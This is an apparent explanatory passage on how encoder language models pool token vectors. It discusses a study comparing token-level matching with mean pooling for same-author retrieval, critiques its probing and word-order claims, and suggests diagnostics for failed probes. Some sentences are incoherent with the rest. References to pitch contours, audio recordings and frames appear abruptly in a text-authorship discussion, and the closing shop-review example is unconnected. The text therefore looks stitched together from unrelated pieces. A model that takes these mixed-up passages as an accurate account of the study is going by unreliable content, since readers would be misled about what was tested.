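*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with mean pooling for finding texts by the same authors. The encoders started from pretrained ModernBERT and learned from the same scholarly texts. Training treated passages from different papers by the same group of authors as related and contrasted them with passages by others in the same field, which made it harder to succeed by recognising the topic.

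Token-level matching found 48.5% of the correct passages in the top 20 results, compared with 12.1% for mean pooling. Averaging adjacent tokens in pairs before matching gave 49.7%, so a little averaging did not make retrieval worse. E5, another mean-pooled encoder, found 16.7% without any training on authorship.

Linear probes performed almost equally well on all the encoders. They predicted average word length with an $R^2$ of 0.575 for the mean-pooled encoder and 0.580 for the one trained with token-level matching. Results for punctuation and common function words were also similar. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that, because the same stylistic features are available in all the encoders, the performance gap comes from how the scoring method uses them.

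The probes only partly support this, because they used averaged hidden states for every encoder. Average word length and punctuation frequency are also averages over a text, so they are among the features most likely to remain after pooling. The probes could not detect a stylistic habit that is visible in individual tokens but lost in the mean.

The encoders also differed in training. Mean pooling spreads the gradient evenly over all tokens, while token-level matching sends it mainly to the tokens that form the best matches. In patching experiments on 148 sets of passages, restoring a single layer's hidden states recovered most correct rankings from layer 10 onwards with mean pooling, but only from layer 16 onwards with token-level matching. The fourfold gap therefore combines the effect of averaging with the effect of training the encoder for averaging. Applying both scoring methods to one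 frozen encoder would separate these effects.

Kulumba and colleagues also argue that token-level matching preserves word order, but the formula doesn't depend on order. Reordering the vectors in either text leaves every best match and the total unchanged, so any information about order has to come from context already in the vectors. For the rising and falling pitch contours, each frame has an exact match in the other recording. The method's advantage is that it keeps tokens separate, but a passage of 130 tokens then needs 130 stored vectors instead of one.

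### When a mean-pooled probe fails

Suppose a linear probe on averaged vectors cannot distinguish questions from statements in new recordings. If the test has enough examples, this is good evidence that a linear classifier will not work on those averages. It is weaker evidence that a nearest-neighbour classifier will fail, because nearest neighbours can succeed where a linear probe fails, as in the XOR example. It is very weak evidence about whether the frame vectors distinguish questions from statements.

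If a linear probe fails on averaged representations, a nonlinear probe on the same averages can show whether the linear probe was too simple. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, averaging did not remove the property. If it also fails, the next step is to examine the separate frames or tokens. A higher score from max pooling than from averaging, especially on long inputs, would suggest that averaging diluted a signal found in only a few of them. If covariance pooling scores higher, the property may depend on which features occur together.

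To test whether a property depends on the order of the vectors, a researcher can train an LSTM or another sequence model to predict it, then train the model again on the same vectors in random order. If the model succeeds only with the original order, the property depends on the sequence in a way that the individual vectors do not encode. The researcher has to shuffle the vectors after the network produces them, because shuffling the audio would also change the context that the network encodes in each frame.

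More complex probes need more labelled data, so their failures are not conclusive either. Bakker and Louizos's attention probe did worse than mean pooling, even though it could have computed the mean exactly. Adding a known signal to some of the token vectors shows how strong that signal must be for each probe to detect it. If a probe misses even a strong artificial signal, its failure on the real property is only weak evidence that the property is absent.

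If a probe can detect a property in the averaged vectors but a search by distance can't, rescaling the vectors or training a projection head may help. Neither can restore a property that averaging has removed. A shop that stored only one average per review would then have to run the reviews through the model again, in shorter passages or with a different pooling method.
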